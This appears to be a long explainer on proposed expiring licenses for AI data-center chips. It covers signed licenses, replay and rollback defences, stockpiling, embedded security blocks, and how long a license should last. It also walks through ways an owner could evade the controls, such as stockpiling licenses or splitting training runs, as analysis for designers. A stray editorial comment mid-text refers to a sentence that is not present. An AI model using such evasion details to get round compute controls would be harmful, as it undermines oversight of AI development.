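# AI chip licenses that expire: renewal periods, offline use and trustworthy clocks

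## How an AI chip license that expires works

An AI chip license that expires is a digitally signed message that lets one particular chip run for a limited time or do a limited amount of work. When the license runs out, the chip stops or slows down until it receives a new one. The chips are data center accelerators, most of them graphics processors (GPUs) designed by Nvidia, that companies use to train and run large AI models. The authorizer, which issues or withholds the licenses, could be a regulator, the manufacturer or a group of states acting together. No AI chip on sale today appears to need such a license.

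A chip license acts on the hardware itself, much like a product key that unlocks a piece of commercial software for a year. It is easy to confuse with an export license, which is a government's permission to ship goods to a certain buyer. A buyer who resells exported chips to a forbidden customer breaks the law, but the export license does not stop the chips from working as well as before.

### Where the idea came from and what it is for

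The proposal reached policymakers in January 2024, when the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*. The report described a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would block the chip from operating unless it had up-to-date firmware and, where the rules required one, a current license key from the manufacturer or a regulator. The same month, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a policy research institute, proposed a similar scheme called "offline licensing" in a working paper. "Offline" means that the chip can verify a license without a network connection.

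According to CNAS, most of the components already exist. iPhones reject unauthorized applications, and Google remotely verifies that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. The hard part is making these features withstand a rich, patient owner with physical access to the chip, which commercial versions rarely have to do. CNAS estimated that this work would take 18 months at best and four years at worst. These figures are very uncertain because they come from policy researchers and nobody had yet attempted the engineering.

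The most immediate use proposed for expiring licenses was enforcing export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and smugglers evade the restrictions by routing chips through third countries. If every exported chip needed renewal, a diverted chip would stop working some time after the authorizer learned of the diversion. CNAS suggested starting with firmware updates for chips already bound for places where diversion is likely. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) write in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, the report of an August 2024 workshop, that chip sellers could benefit too, because a government that can deactivate diverted chips has less reason to extend its controls to more countries. They concede that governments might want extremely high confidence before rolling back any existing controls.

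Theft is a simpler case. A stolen chip that nobody renews is worth only what remains on its license (plus spare parts).

The most ambitious use is an agreement between states to halt or cap large training runs, the months-long computations that produce new AI models. Each side would worry that the other was secretly breaking the agreement. If the chips on both sides stopped working unless a joint body regularly renewed their licenses, a state that broke the agreement would lose its computing power within a known time. O'Gara and colleagues expect this to build confidence that both sides are complying. However, this use also sets the mechanism against its most capable opponent. A state that wants out of a treaty has far more resources than a smuggler with a soldering iron and perhaps the help of a laboratory, including national laboratories, thousands of chips to practice on, and the legal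 power to order its own engineers to help.

### One license from request to halt

Take a chip whose licenses each last thirty days. (The figure is only for illustration; how long the validity period should be is a hard question in its own right.)

Before the chip leaves the factory, the manufacturer writes into it an identity number and the authorizer's public key, which is used to check digital signatures. The public key is one of a matched pair of numbers. The authorizer keeps the other number, the private key, secret and uses it to compute a signature from the text of a message. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the signature fits the text, but nobody can feasibly produce a fitting signature without the private key. If a single character of the message changes, the check fails. An owner who takes the chip apart and reads out everything inside it still can't write a valid license,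 because the chip doesn't contain the private key.

The owner might instead try to replace the public key, so the key should be stored in write-once memory. This memory consists of microscopic fuses (eFuses) or antifuses that a pulse of current changes permanently.

In many designs, the license check is done by firmware, the low-level software that starts a device and manages its hardware. Firmware can be replaced so that manufacturers can fix bugs, but an owner who could install their own version would leave out the license check. Secure boot prevents this. When the chip powers on, a small program fixed in the silicon runs first and starts the firmware only if it has a valid signature from the manufacturer.

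To get a license, the chip produces a request containing its identity number and, in some designs, a nonce, which is a random number used only once. The request can travel over a network or on a memory stick. The authorizer looks up the chip and checks, for example, whether anyone has reported it stolen and whether its owner let inspectors in last month. If the answers are satisfactory, the authorizer writes a short message containing the chip's identity number, the nonce if there is one, and the license period, such as thirty days. It then signs the message and sends it back.

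The chip checks the license's signature, then checks that the license contains the chip's own identity number, so that a license for one chip won't work on another. It also has to check that the license is new, because an old license's signature remains valid. Presenting an old license as if it were new is called a replay. Without a defense against replays, a single license would last forever.

One defense against reuse of an old license is the nonce, a random number the chip produces for each request. The chip accepts only a reply that contains the latest nonce, so it rejects last month's reply. Engineers call this challenge-response. The other defense is a serial number on each license together with a monotonic counter on the chip, a stored number that can only increase. The chip accepts license 8 only if the highest number it has recorded is 7 or less, and then it records 8. A counter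 license needs no fresh request, so the authorizer can send one unasked or several at once. This is convenient for a remote site, but it also lets an owner stockpile licenses to outlast a later refusal. James Petrie, a researcher at the Future of Life Institute, has worked out two designs for such licenses in detail, one as a firmware update and one built into the chip's circuitry.

Once the chip has accepted the license, it has an allowance of thirty days, which decreases as the chip works. The chip must keep a record of the remaining allowance that survives a power cut. The owner could also try a rollback, which means restoring a device's memory to an earlier state. Restoring the record from the first day would restore the full allowance. Firmware can be rolled back too, by reinstalling an old version that has a genuine signature but also a known security hole. A monotonic counter helps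 against both kinds of rollback because it holds a number that nobody can decrease, which the chip can compare with the restored record or the firmware's version number.

A designer could build that counter from write-once fuses, but a chip has a limited number of them. If a chip has 1,024 to spare, they last 85 years when it burns one at each monthly renewal, but only 17 hours when it burns one for every minute of use. A designer who wants a fine-grained record therefore has to keep at least part of it in rewritable memory, which is vulnerable to rollback.

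The owner's software starts trying to renew the license some days before the allowance reaches zero. The time between the first attempt and the end of the old license is the renewal margin, which allows for ordinary delays such as a network fault or an official on holiday. If a new license arrives in time, the allowance goes up again and the computation continues without interruption. Otherwise the chip halts. This doesn't damage it, and a license that comes a month late will start it again.

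### Why proposals rely on expiry and not on an "off" signal

Letting a chip run freely and sending it a command to stop when something goes wrong works only if the command reaches the chip, although it seems simpler than using a license that expires. A smuggled chip is in an unknown building, quite possibly behind a firewall or with no outside connection, and its owner has every reason to block the command. The owner could do so by unplugging a cable or, if the signal comes by radio, by putting the chip in a metal box. The authorizer also couldn't tell whether the command had worked, because a chip that never received it and a chip that obeyed it look alike from outside.

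An expiring license requires the chip's owner to keep supplying signed renewals. Blocking messages to the chip also blocks the renewals, so the license lapses. To disable the chip, the authorizer only has to stop signing renewals. It doesn't need to know where the chip is or be able to reach it.

<!-- Correction: delete the preceding sentence, which begins "I think of a parking meter"; it is garbled and in the first person. -->

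Expiry has two disadvantages compared with an off signal. The first is that it is slow. A chip renewed yesterday keeps running until its license ends, whatever its owner does today. This delay is the tradeoff for not having to reach the chip to shut it off. The second is that a breakdown in renewal, such as a lost key or a long outage at the authorizer, stops chips that honest owners should be able to use, whereas a breakdown in an off signal leaves chips running that should have stopped.

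A stolen signing key is less dangerous with expiring licenses than with a remote off switch. With an off switch, the thief could sign shutdown signals and disable every reachable chip at once. A thief who can sign licenses can defeat the scheme by keeping chips running without permission, but can't use the key to shut them down. A renewal request also need contain only an identity number and a nonce, which fits CNAS's insistence that on-chip governance requires neither secret monitoring of users nor insecure back doors.

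### Calendar time, running time and work done

"Thirty days" can mean several things. Suppose a chip receives its license on 1 March and then spends ten days switched off for repairs.

A license that counts calendar time ends on a set date, such as 31 March, however much the chip has been used. This is the easiest rule to write into a contract or a treaty, because everyone knows the date on which the last license ends. But the chip must also be able to determine the date, even after it has been without power, so it needs a trusted time source, meaning a clock or time signal that the owner cannot shift without being detected.

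If the license counts running time, the ten idle days don't use up any of the allowance, and the chip, otherwise in constant use, stops on 10 April. The chip only has to track how long it has been switched on. But an owner can save up the allowance by leaving chips switched off, and could start up a warehouse of licensed chips years after the authorizer stopped renewing.

A license can also limit the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs. An allowance equal to thirty days at full speed lasts sixty days, until 10 May, if the chip runs at half load. This kind of limit is the closest match to rules about training runs, which regulators have tended to write in operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report any system trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, as O'Gara and colleagues note. Spread over 100,000 chips, that is 10<sup>21</sup> operations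 each. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second at its 16-bit peak, so if training achieves 40 percent of that, the allowance lasts 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. The same chip does roughly twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, so the authorizer has to decide what counts as one operation. A limit on each chip caps a training run only if the authorizer also limits how many licensed chips the run can use.

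### The position in December 2026

Congress is considering a related measure on tracking where chips are. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that Senator Tim Scott, the last committee leader whose approval the act needed, agreed on 3 December to its inclusion in the annual defense bill. Negotiators had not yet released the defense bill's final text, and Congress had not passed it. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) lists on-site audits, legal attestations and location trackers as possible mechanisms. A version from June, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, adds that nothing in it directs the department to require mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch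 or geofencing mechanism". An expiring license would surely count as such a mechanism, though the clause does not ban them. Nvidia will also require some overseas cloud providers to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies which chips they have and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs.

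Bill Foster, a Democratic representative from Illinois and a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, is the politician closest to the licensing idea. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to make regulators write rules on tracking chips and on preventing unlicensed ones from booting. The Chip Security Act covers only the tracking. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), Foster now intends to propose the stricter half next year, which would require advanced processors to have a license to operate and to verify it before going online. His party will control the House by then, with at least 259 seats according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A single check at start-up would stop a chip that never had a license, but the license has to expire to stop a chip whose owner breaks the rules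 later.

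## Design papers on how a license is counted and renewed

The most detailed published designs put the license check either in the firmware of existing chips or in the circuits of future ones. They differ in what the chip must store and how often it must receive a message from the authorizer. Both differences affect how easily an owner can stockpile licenses.

### Numbered licenses and a meter of clock cycles

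Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, describes a deliberately minimal license that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each license is a small signed file that contains the chip's identity number, a license number, and the number of clock cycles the chip may run, but no date. A clock cycle is one tick of the pulse that synchronizes a processor's circuits.

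When the chip starts, secure boot checks the firmware. The firmware then looks in the chip's memory for a license with a valid signature, the right identity number and a license number higher than any it has recorded. It also rejects a license with an unreasonable allowance, such as a negative number.

If no license passes, the chip reports an error and does not compute. Otherwise it records the license number, adds the allowed cycles to its meter and starts computing. It has to record the number first, because a power cut during the work could otherwise leave a used license looking unused. The meter counts down as the chip runs. When it reaches zero, the chip halts and checks for another license, so an owner who has stored several sees little interruption.

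License numbers only have to rise, so an owner who loads license 10 before licenses 8 and 9 loses both of them.

Petrie's example license allows 10<sup>15</sup> cycles. The paper doesn't convert this into time, but at 1.7 billion cycles a second (1.7 GHz), a plausible speed for a data center GPU, the sum is easy:

10<sup>15</sup> ÷ (1.7 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days

If the owner halves the clock speed, the same license lasts 13.6 days, but the chip still runs 10<sup>15</sup> cycles and does about the same amount of work. The owner might gain slightly, because the memory runs on its own clock and a slower processor wastes fewer cycles waiting for data. An idle chip doesn't use up its license, and a license keeps indefinitely until someone loads it.

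So the authorizer knows how much computing a license permits, but not when it will run out. This is a problem for a treaty that requires chips to stop by a certain date. It's less of one for catching smuggled chips, because a smuggler who slows the chips down to make their licenses last longer gets no extra computing from them.

Petrie chose cycles partly because every AI chip can count them and they track usage time closely, which makes them a simple basis for regulation. The design only needs to switch chips on or off, so it doesn't need a finer measure. O'Gara and colleagues list several alternatives, including uses of the arithmetic units, data moved to memory, data moved between chips, and energy. Some of these give more information about the kind of work. Heavy traffic between chips, for instance, suggests that many of them are working on one model. Using several meters would also make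 tampering harder, because an owner would have to falsify all of them consistently. In the firmware design, a chip whose readings disagree could discard the rest of its allowance.

A drawback of the design is that the owner loses the rest of the current license whenever the chip loses power. The chip permanently stores which licenses it has used, but not how much time is left on the current one. Storing that would require memory that the chip can rewrite and the owner can't, which is much harder to provide than a counter that only goes up. If the power fails on the second day, the owner loses about five days of use on a 6.8-day license, or about four weeks on a 30-day license.

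This is a reason to make licenses small. But the safest place to record license numbers is write-once memory, and Petrie guesses that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits there, which favors fewer, larger licenses. Petrie infers that the H100 has the right kind of memory because Nvidia's product brief mentions secure boot and rollback protection, but how much of that memory is unused isn't public.

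A chip without such memory could use challenge-response licenses instead, so it wouldn't have to trust any local record of past licenses. This would make the system more complicated and require an exchange of messages at every start.

Both versions rely on one piece of firmware for all the checking. That firmware includes the authorizer's public key, so anyone who obtained the manufacturer's signing key could produce official-looking firmware with a different public key or no license check. Petrie also accepts that physical attacks could defeat the design, but he argues that they might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That seems a reasonable defense against smugglers but a weak one against states.

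### A random number from every block

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes replacing the single check with thousands of them. Each check is a small circuit, called a "security block", placed among the chip's ordinary logic to do a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data. When a block's allowance runs out, it stops doing that job and the chip's results become useless. An owner who defeats one block gains almost nothing, because they must still defeat the rest without damaging the logic around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors in an H100.

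A renewal works as follows:

1. Each block generates its own 128-bit nonce.
2. The chip collects the nonces, and the owner passes them to the authorizer.
3. The authorizer signs a license for each nonce it approves.
4. Each block checks the signature against a public key that the manufacturer has built into the circuit, and checks that the license fits its latest nonce.
5. If both checks succeed, the block adds the permitted amount to its allowance.

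The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on, and it falls by one with each operation that the block lets through.

An old license would work again only if a block happened to produce the same nonce twice or to match another block's. Petrie estimates the chance of a match at about 10<sup>-25</sup>, even after five years in which a million chips with a thousand blocks each receive two licenses a day. (Those assumptions multiply to 3.65 trillion past licenses and not the 36 trillion in the paper, so the chance is ten times smaller still.)

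Since nothing has to survive a power cut, the owner has no stored record to roll back. But after a restart, even an honest owner's chip has no allowance and can do nothing until the authorizer replies, whereas a chip with the firmware design can restart by itself if it has a spare license in memory. A large site would need to reach the authorizer after every power failure and every time its staff restarted a faulty machine. The paper suggests making licenses last for days, so that operators have time to repair a broken connection, with satellite links or couriers as a backup, but longer licenses don't help a chip that has just lost power. The operator of an air-gapped site might also not want to send out the nonces, which total roughly 10 kilobytes.

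Because the blocks hold no secrets, an owner who takes a chip apart finds nothing worth copying, but another drawback is that a block can't prove which chip it belongs to. A license works for whichever block produced the nonce, so an owner could request licenses in the name of a declared chip that is switched off and use them on a smuggled one. The authorizer can limit how many chips' worth of licenses each owner receives, but it needs other evidence, such as an identity key elsewhere on the chip, to tell which chips are using them.

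Petrie suggests mixing several kinds of block on one chip, so that a way around one kind wouldn't unlock them all. In one alternative, meant for designers who don't trust the random number generator, the block makes its nonce from its identity number and a stored count of the licenses it has used. It burns one antifuse for each license, so with the daily licenses Petrie assumes, every block needs about 2,000 antifuses to last five years. Because the next nonce is predictable, an authorizer could sign licenses in advance, much as with numbered licenses.

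Another kind of block guards against quantum computers, which might one day break common public-key signatures. The block shares a secret 256-bit key with the authorizer, which uses it to produce a reply that only this block will accept. This puts a secret back on the chip, so every block needs a different key. Otherwise, someone who extracted the key from one block could unlock many. The paper doesn't tie this version to a particular license interval.

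The last alternative uses no cryptography. The manufacturer burns 10,000 secret bits into each block and gives the authorizer a copy. The block's nonce selects 50 of those bits, and a valid license consists of their values. Each license reveals up to 50 more bits to the owner, so Petrie assumes monthly renewal. Daily renewal could reveal the whole secret in 200 days. About 100 licenses over five years would reveal at most 5,000 bits, or half the secret. An owner who knew half the bits would have to guess about 25 of the 50 in each request, which takes around 2<sup>25</sup> attempts, or roughly a year with a one-second delay per attempt.

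This estimate looks too generous. Some requests will, by chance, be mostly for bits that the owner already knows. If each guess faces a new request, the average number of attempts falls to (4/3)<sup>50</sup>, or 1.8 million. At one attempt a second, that takes about three weeks, which is less than the month of use that a correct guess would give the owner. These blocks would still be useful as a backup on a chip where most blocks use signatures, which is how the paper proposes using them.

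### What an expired chip can still do

Both designs above stop the chip completely. Under the earlier "offline licensing" proposal by Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a GPU drops to 1 percent of its computing performance when its license expires, according to Ansari (2026) in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*.

One percent is very little for either an honest business that has missed a renewal or a cheat. A training run that took 29 days on licensed chips would take about eight years on the same chips after expiry. But an owner with 100,000 expired chips would still have the equivalent of about 1,000 licensed ones, which may matter if the purpose of licensing is to halt AI development in a whole country and not just to make stolen chips worthless.

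O'Gara and colleagues describe the RAND scheme as having three parts: licenses, meters that track use, and "throttling actions" that reduce what a chip can do without a license. Throttling can apply to just one capability. For example, a chip with restricted memory transfers could still do calculations that need little data. Throttling can therefore target AI training, although owners then have an incentive to find forms of training that the restriction doesn't affect.

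RAND pointed to Intel On Demand as a commercial precedent. Intel sold server processors with some features locked, and customers could unlock them with a one-time payment or a license based on use. Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative* reports that critics saw this as paying twice for the same silicon. Intel archived the project's public code repository in November 2025, and it's unclear whether the product was ever widely adopted. The precedent shows that a manufacturer can sell chips whose functions depend on a license. It provides little evidence about whether the locks would stop a determined owner, because most companies that buy servers wouldn't attack the hardware to avoid a fee.

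Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) give the most thought to what a chip should be allowed to do after its license expires, in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*. They would place the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, the "guarantee processor", through which all data and instructions pass. This processor could require an "operating license" for particular actions, such as very large training runs, or for any use of the chip. When the license expired, the chip could fall back to a "baseline ruleset", a set of uses the authorizer can never withdraw.

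The baseline might allow any computation on a group of chips too small to be dangerous, as well as specific programs that authorities had approved as safe, such as one particular AI model running with its safeguards in place. Most chips that only run finished models could then operate without a license, and owners would need one mainly to develop new models. A late renewal would do much less damage, and the authorizer would have much less power over owners. But nobody could withdraw these permissions later. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that authorities couldn't reliably force owners to fix a loophole in the baseline, and that a model might turn out to be dangerous long after its approval.

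An operating license could also involve signatures from several governments. If any one government's signature is enough, none can shut down another's chips, but each can keep its own running. If all of them must sign, each can veto the license for everyone's chips. Petrie and colleagues mention requiring a majority as another option. No government could then grant or block a license alone, but a coalition could shut out the rest.

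In the same proposal, the guarantee processor could also require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. The authorizer could shorten or lengthen the interval as circumstances changed. This works much like a three-month license, except that the renewal can also bring new rules.

The operating license and the update rule both depend on time rather than work done, so the chip has to measure how much time has passed. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo on the same idea, lists a real-time clock that the tamper-detection system protects, and a power source, such as batteries, that works when the chip is unplugged. The designs that count cycles or operations need neither component.

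The table compares the designs. Where a paper leaves a point open, the entry gives what the design would require in order to work.

| Design | What the chip must remember through a power cut | Which way messages travel | Is a clock needed? | What happens at expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, numbered licenses | Highest license number used | To the chip | No, it counts cycles | Chip halts |
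| Firmware, request at start-up | Nothing | Both ways | No | Chip halts |
| Embedded blocks, random nonces | Nothing | Both ways, and again after every restart | No, it counts operations | Blocks stop essential logic |
| Embedded blocks, stored counter | Number of licenses used | To the chip, if the authorizer signs in advance | No | Blocks stop essential logic |
| RAND offline licensing | Which licenses it has used | To the chip | Only if the license counts calendar time | Performance falls to 1 percent |
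| Operating license with a guarantee processor | The time and the current rules | To the chip | Yes | Baseline uses only, or a halt |

### Stockpiling

How an owner could build up a reserve of licenses or allowance depends on the type of license.

The owner can save numbered licenses for later use. Suppose an authorizer sends a remote site a year's supply of the 6.8-day licenses in January, 54 per chip, and discovers a violation in February. It cannot cancel the licenses already sent, so the site can continue for most of the year. The owner can still save up licenses if the authorizer sends them one at a time. If a new license arrives every 6.8 days and the owner runs the chip only half the time, the owner will have about 27 unused licenses after a year, enough for six months of continuous running.

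The authorizer can't treat every request for spare licenses as suspicious. A power cut destroys whatever remains of the current license, so an honest owner with unreliable electricity also needs spares.

The remedy in Petrie's firmware paper is to make owners prove they have used their earlier licenses before they receive more. The chip would sign a statement, called an attestation, of the highest license number it has recorded. The authorizer would send license 9 only after seeing that the chip had started license 8. The owner would then have at most the current license and one spare, enough for 13.6 days of running in the example. If the authorizer allowed three spares to cover power cuts, this would rise to 27 days.

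This remedy makes numbered licenses much less convenient, because messages now have to travel out of the chip as well as in. It also requires a private key on the chip to sign the statement, and an owner who extracted that key could forge proof of use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) raises this problem for a form of location tracking that relies on the same kind of key, noting that it's unclear whether current chips could withstand a physical attack to extract it.

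An owner can't save challenge-response licenses for later, but the embedded blocks still let the owner stockpile time. Each license adds to the allowance, and Petrie's four rules for the allowance don't include an upper limit. If each license is worth 30 days and the owner renews every day, the allowance grows by a net 29 days per day. The chip has 290 days in reserve after ten days and more than two years after a month.

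The reserve would disappear if the chip lost power, which provides some protection. But data centers have backup generators, and an owner planning to break an agreement would make sure they worked.

The design therefore needs a ceiling. Instead of always adding the full amount, a block could apply this rule:

new allowance = the smaller of (old allowance + amount in the license) and the ceiling

If each license adds 30 days of running time and the block has a ceiling of 35, an owner can renew five days early without losing anything. However often the owner renews, the chip never has more than 35 days left, which is the validity period plus the renewal margin. A ceiling in the block is more dependable than having the authorizer refuse early requests, because the authorizer would have to know which chip sent each request, and it can't tell that from random nonces alone.

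The firmware design doesn't need this rule. Its chip loads a new license only at start-up or when the meter reaches zero, so the meter never contains more than one license's worth of cycles.

Even with a ceiling on running time, a chip that is powered on but unused can keep up to 35 days on its meter indefinitely. An end date on every license would prevent this and make hoarded license files worthless, but the chip would then need a trusted time source. A firmware update that changed the authorizer's public key would also cancel old licenses, but an owner who was stockpiling them would be unlikely to install it voluntarily. The flexible-guarantee proposal addresses this with its three-month update rule, which also relies on a clock.

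Proof that a chip has used its licenses doesn't show what it used them for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a scheme in which the chip periodically issues certificates instead of receiving licenses, and limits its own functions if it doesn't receive a confirmation within an expected time. Each certificate can be linked to an amount of computation. If an inspector knows how many chips an owner has, and the owner claims they were busy nearly all year, the owner can account for that computation only by handing over all the certificates.

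An owner could avoid this by claiming that the chips were idle. Petrie and colleagues reply that a guarantee processor could confirm whether a chip was really idle or switched off. Together, these checks would make it hard to hide a training run behind regular renewals. However, they require far more information to leave the site than a license number does.

### How far the designs are from working hardware

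Ansari, a computing researcher at the University of Chester, reviewed 20 proposed mechanisms for governing AI through hardware and rated each on a four-point scale. "Currently deployable" means that a functional prototype or a production system exists. "Near-term" means that the mechanism needs engineering work but no fundamental research. "Requires R&D" means that it's plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" means that there is no clear way to build it. The ratings most relevant to expiring licenses are these:

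| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| Metering computation on the chip | Requires R&D |
| Periodic renewal of a signed certificate by a regulator | Requires R&D to resist capable adversaries; near-term if it builds on existing commercial security features |
| Off-switches embedded in the hardware | Requires R&D |
| Slowing or disabling a chip by withholding its license | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
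| Licensing of large training runs | Currently deployable as a reporting duty; requires R&D if the hardware enforces it |
| Signatures from several parties before a training run | Speculative |

The ratings are based on published literature, not tests. Much of that literature was written by the people who proposed the mechanisms, and Ansari's description of the embedded blocks repeats the transistor counts from the paper that introduced them. Where sources disagreed about readiness, the review took the more cautious view. It is best read as an informed outsider's summary of documented work, and it could miss secret or commercial work.

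The review includes no working prototype of any of these license designs. The August 2024 flexHEG memo forecast that a concerted effort could demonstrate convincing prototypes of its broader system by the end of 2025. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues were confident that some version was feasible, but warned that early versions might have to compromise on security and rule complexity. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, include offline licensing in their plan for a worldwide pause on large training runs, but concede that some of the plan's mechanisms, particularly those that change the hardware, are not ready to deploy.

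The firmware license should be the easiest to try. In 2024, Petrie estimated three months for a proof of concept, six for a more robust version, and as little as a year until deployment. These estimates cover how long the engineering might take once a manufacturer decided to do it, so the lack of a product more than two years later doesn't refute them, but it does mean that nobody outside a chip company has been able to check them. For mechanisms built into the hardware, Ansari notes that CNAS allowed another four years after development for the chips to become widespread enough.

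Anyone can check on paper that a license number blocks replays, that an allowance without a ceiling can grow to years, or that 10,000 blocks fit on a chip. Whether the chip really stops depends on the details of the particular product. Petrie says only that defenses against attacks that disable the halt depend on how the manufacturer implements the halt, and the relevant details of AI chips aren't public. For the embedded blocks, someone would have to audit a chip's whole layout to make sure that no useful calculation can avoid them. Ansari notes that nobody has published how much performance a chip would lose if all its data passed through the guarantee processor.

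Petrie recognizes that a flaw in the security blocks could also stop a chip that has a valid license, and expects the usual methods of testing chip components to control this risk. But each block must be very reliable because a chip has so many. If one block in a million were faulty, and any faulty block could spoil the chip's results, about 1 percent of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail.

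## Calculations of how long a license should last

The design papers mention license lengths from one day to three months but give little arithmetic to support them. A shorter license stops a cheat sooner but also gives an honest owner less time to fix a failed renewal. The calculations below are new and use a simple model, except where a figure is credited to a paper.

### Use left after a refusal

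Suppose a chip runs constantly, each license lasts for a validity period T, and the owner loads a new license only when the old one ends. If the authorizer stops renewing at a random moment, the chip is equally likely to be at any point in its license:

average residual use = T/2

worst residual use = T

An owner with k unused licenses in store can run those as well:

average residual use = (k + 1/2)T

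worst residual use = (k + 1)T

One spare 30-day license triples the average time a chip can keep running after renewals stop, from 15 days to 45, and doubles the worst case from 30 to 60. An owner with ten spare weekly licenses can keep a chip running for up to 77 days, longer than an owner with a new 60-day license and no spares.

The average is the right figure for events the owner doesn't plan, such as a theft, or an accident elsewhere that leads governments to order a halt. The worst case is realistic for an owner who intends to break an agreement, because that owner can renew the license just before turning inspectors away.

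In practice, owners would renew early. If they start renewing after a fraction f of the license period T has passed, the renewal margin is (1 − f)T. The worst residual use is T if the new license replaces the old one, or (2 − f)T if the new license is added to the time left on the old one. The table assumes f = 2/3.

| Validity period | Average left if the owner renews only at expiry | Renewal margin | Worst case, new license replaces old | Worst case, new license adds to old |
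|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 12 hours | 8 hours | 1 day | 1 day 8 hours |
| 7 days | 3.5 days | 2 days 8 hours | 7 days | 9 days 8 hours |
| 30 days | 15 days | 10 days | 30 days | 40 days |
| 90 days | 45 days | 30 days | 90 days | 120 days |

Under both rules, the worst residual use equals the time between renewals plus the renewal margin. Replacement looks stricter because it makes owners renew more often, every 20 days for a 30-day license, compared with every 30 days if the time adds up. If an authorizer wants chips to stop within a week and owners want three days to deal with faults, the chips have to renew every four days under either rule.

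Early renewal also raises the average time a chip can keep running after it is refused a new license. Chips that replace a 30-day license on day 20 always have between 10 and 30 days left, so a refusal at a random time leaves them 20 days on average, compared with 15 if they renew only at expiry.

### How much training fits into the remaining time

With the H100's exact 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, and 40 percent utilization as before, 10,000 H100s perform

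10,000 × 989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400 ≈ 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a day.

A cluster of 100,000 chips takes about 29 days to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold in the revoked US order. Ansari notes that the European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers at 10<sup>25</sup>, which the same cluster passes in about three days.

The last row of the next table is for the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation that can perform at most roughly 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second.

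| Cluster | Operations a day | Time to reach 10<sup>26</sup> | Share of a 10<sup>26</sup> run done in 1 day | In 7 days | In 30 days | In 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 3.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 293 days | 0.3% | 2.4% | 10% | 31% |
| 100,000 H100s | 3.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 29 days | 3.4% | 24% | 103% | 308% |
| 100,000 B200s | 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 13 days | 7.8% | 54% | 233% | 700% |

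A 30-day license is therefore too long to enforce a cap of 10<sup>26</sup> operations on 100,000 H100s, because an owner who had just renewed every chip could complete a forbidden run before the licenses expired. A 7-day license would leave time for about a quarter of the run on H100s, but more than half on B200s.

A period that is short enough for today's clusters will probably be too long for later ones. Ansari cites an estimate that the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Writing the license in operations would remove the effect of faster chips, but the owner could still add more of them. In general, the longest period that keeps residual use below a cap is

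T = cap ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per day).

For a state with a million H100s and a cap of 10<sup>26</sup>, the license would last 2.9 days. This assumes the state could make all million chips work efficiently on one model, which would be difficult.

Even this is too generous, because a secret run starts before the authorizer refuses to renew:

time available for the run = time until refusal + residual use

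Suppose the authorizer needs 14 days to discover a run on 100,000 H100s. With 7-day licenses, the run ends by day 21, at most 72 percent complete. On 100,000 B200s, the run finishes on day 13, before the authorizer discovers it, so no license period is short enough to stop it.

Renewals could speed up detection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests making renewal depend on chips reporting their activity, their location or their compliance with limits. If those reports always exposed a forbidden run, an owner who started one just after renewing would fail the next check. The chips would stop within T of the start, or within (2 − f)T if unused license time carries over. However, this approach depends heavily on reports from hardware that the owner controls.

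Training software regularly saves its progress, so if the chips halt when a run is 72 percent complete, the owner could finish it on chips that need no license. Al Ramiah and colleagues point out that an owner can also divide a large run into smaller ones that each stay under a cap on individual chips. Expiry can stop an owner whom the authorizer already suspects, but it doesn't help the authorizer detect that several permitted jobs belong to one forbidden run.

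The head start an agreement can tolerate depends on what that head start is worth. Petrie and colleagues mention a simple game-theory model in which an agreement is stable if detection is fast enough to keep a cheat's chance of winning the race at or below 75 percent, participants see at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without coordination, and they value winning at less than 1.5 times the existing balance of power. If losing and catastrophe both count as zero, cheating at those limits is worth 0.75 × 0.9 × 1.5 ≈ 1.01, about the same as the value of 1 for keeping the agreement. But nobody knows how many days of computing would give a cheat a 75 percent chance of winning, so the model can't yet be used to calculate a license length.

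### Chips that expire on different days

If every chip in a cluster has the same expiry date, the whole cluster works until that date and then stops. If the dates are spread evenly over 30 days, a cluster of 100,000 chips loses about 3,300 a day, or one every 26 seconds.

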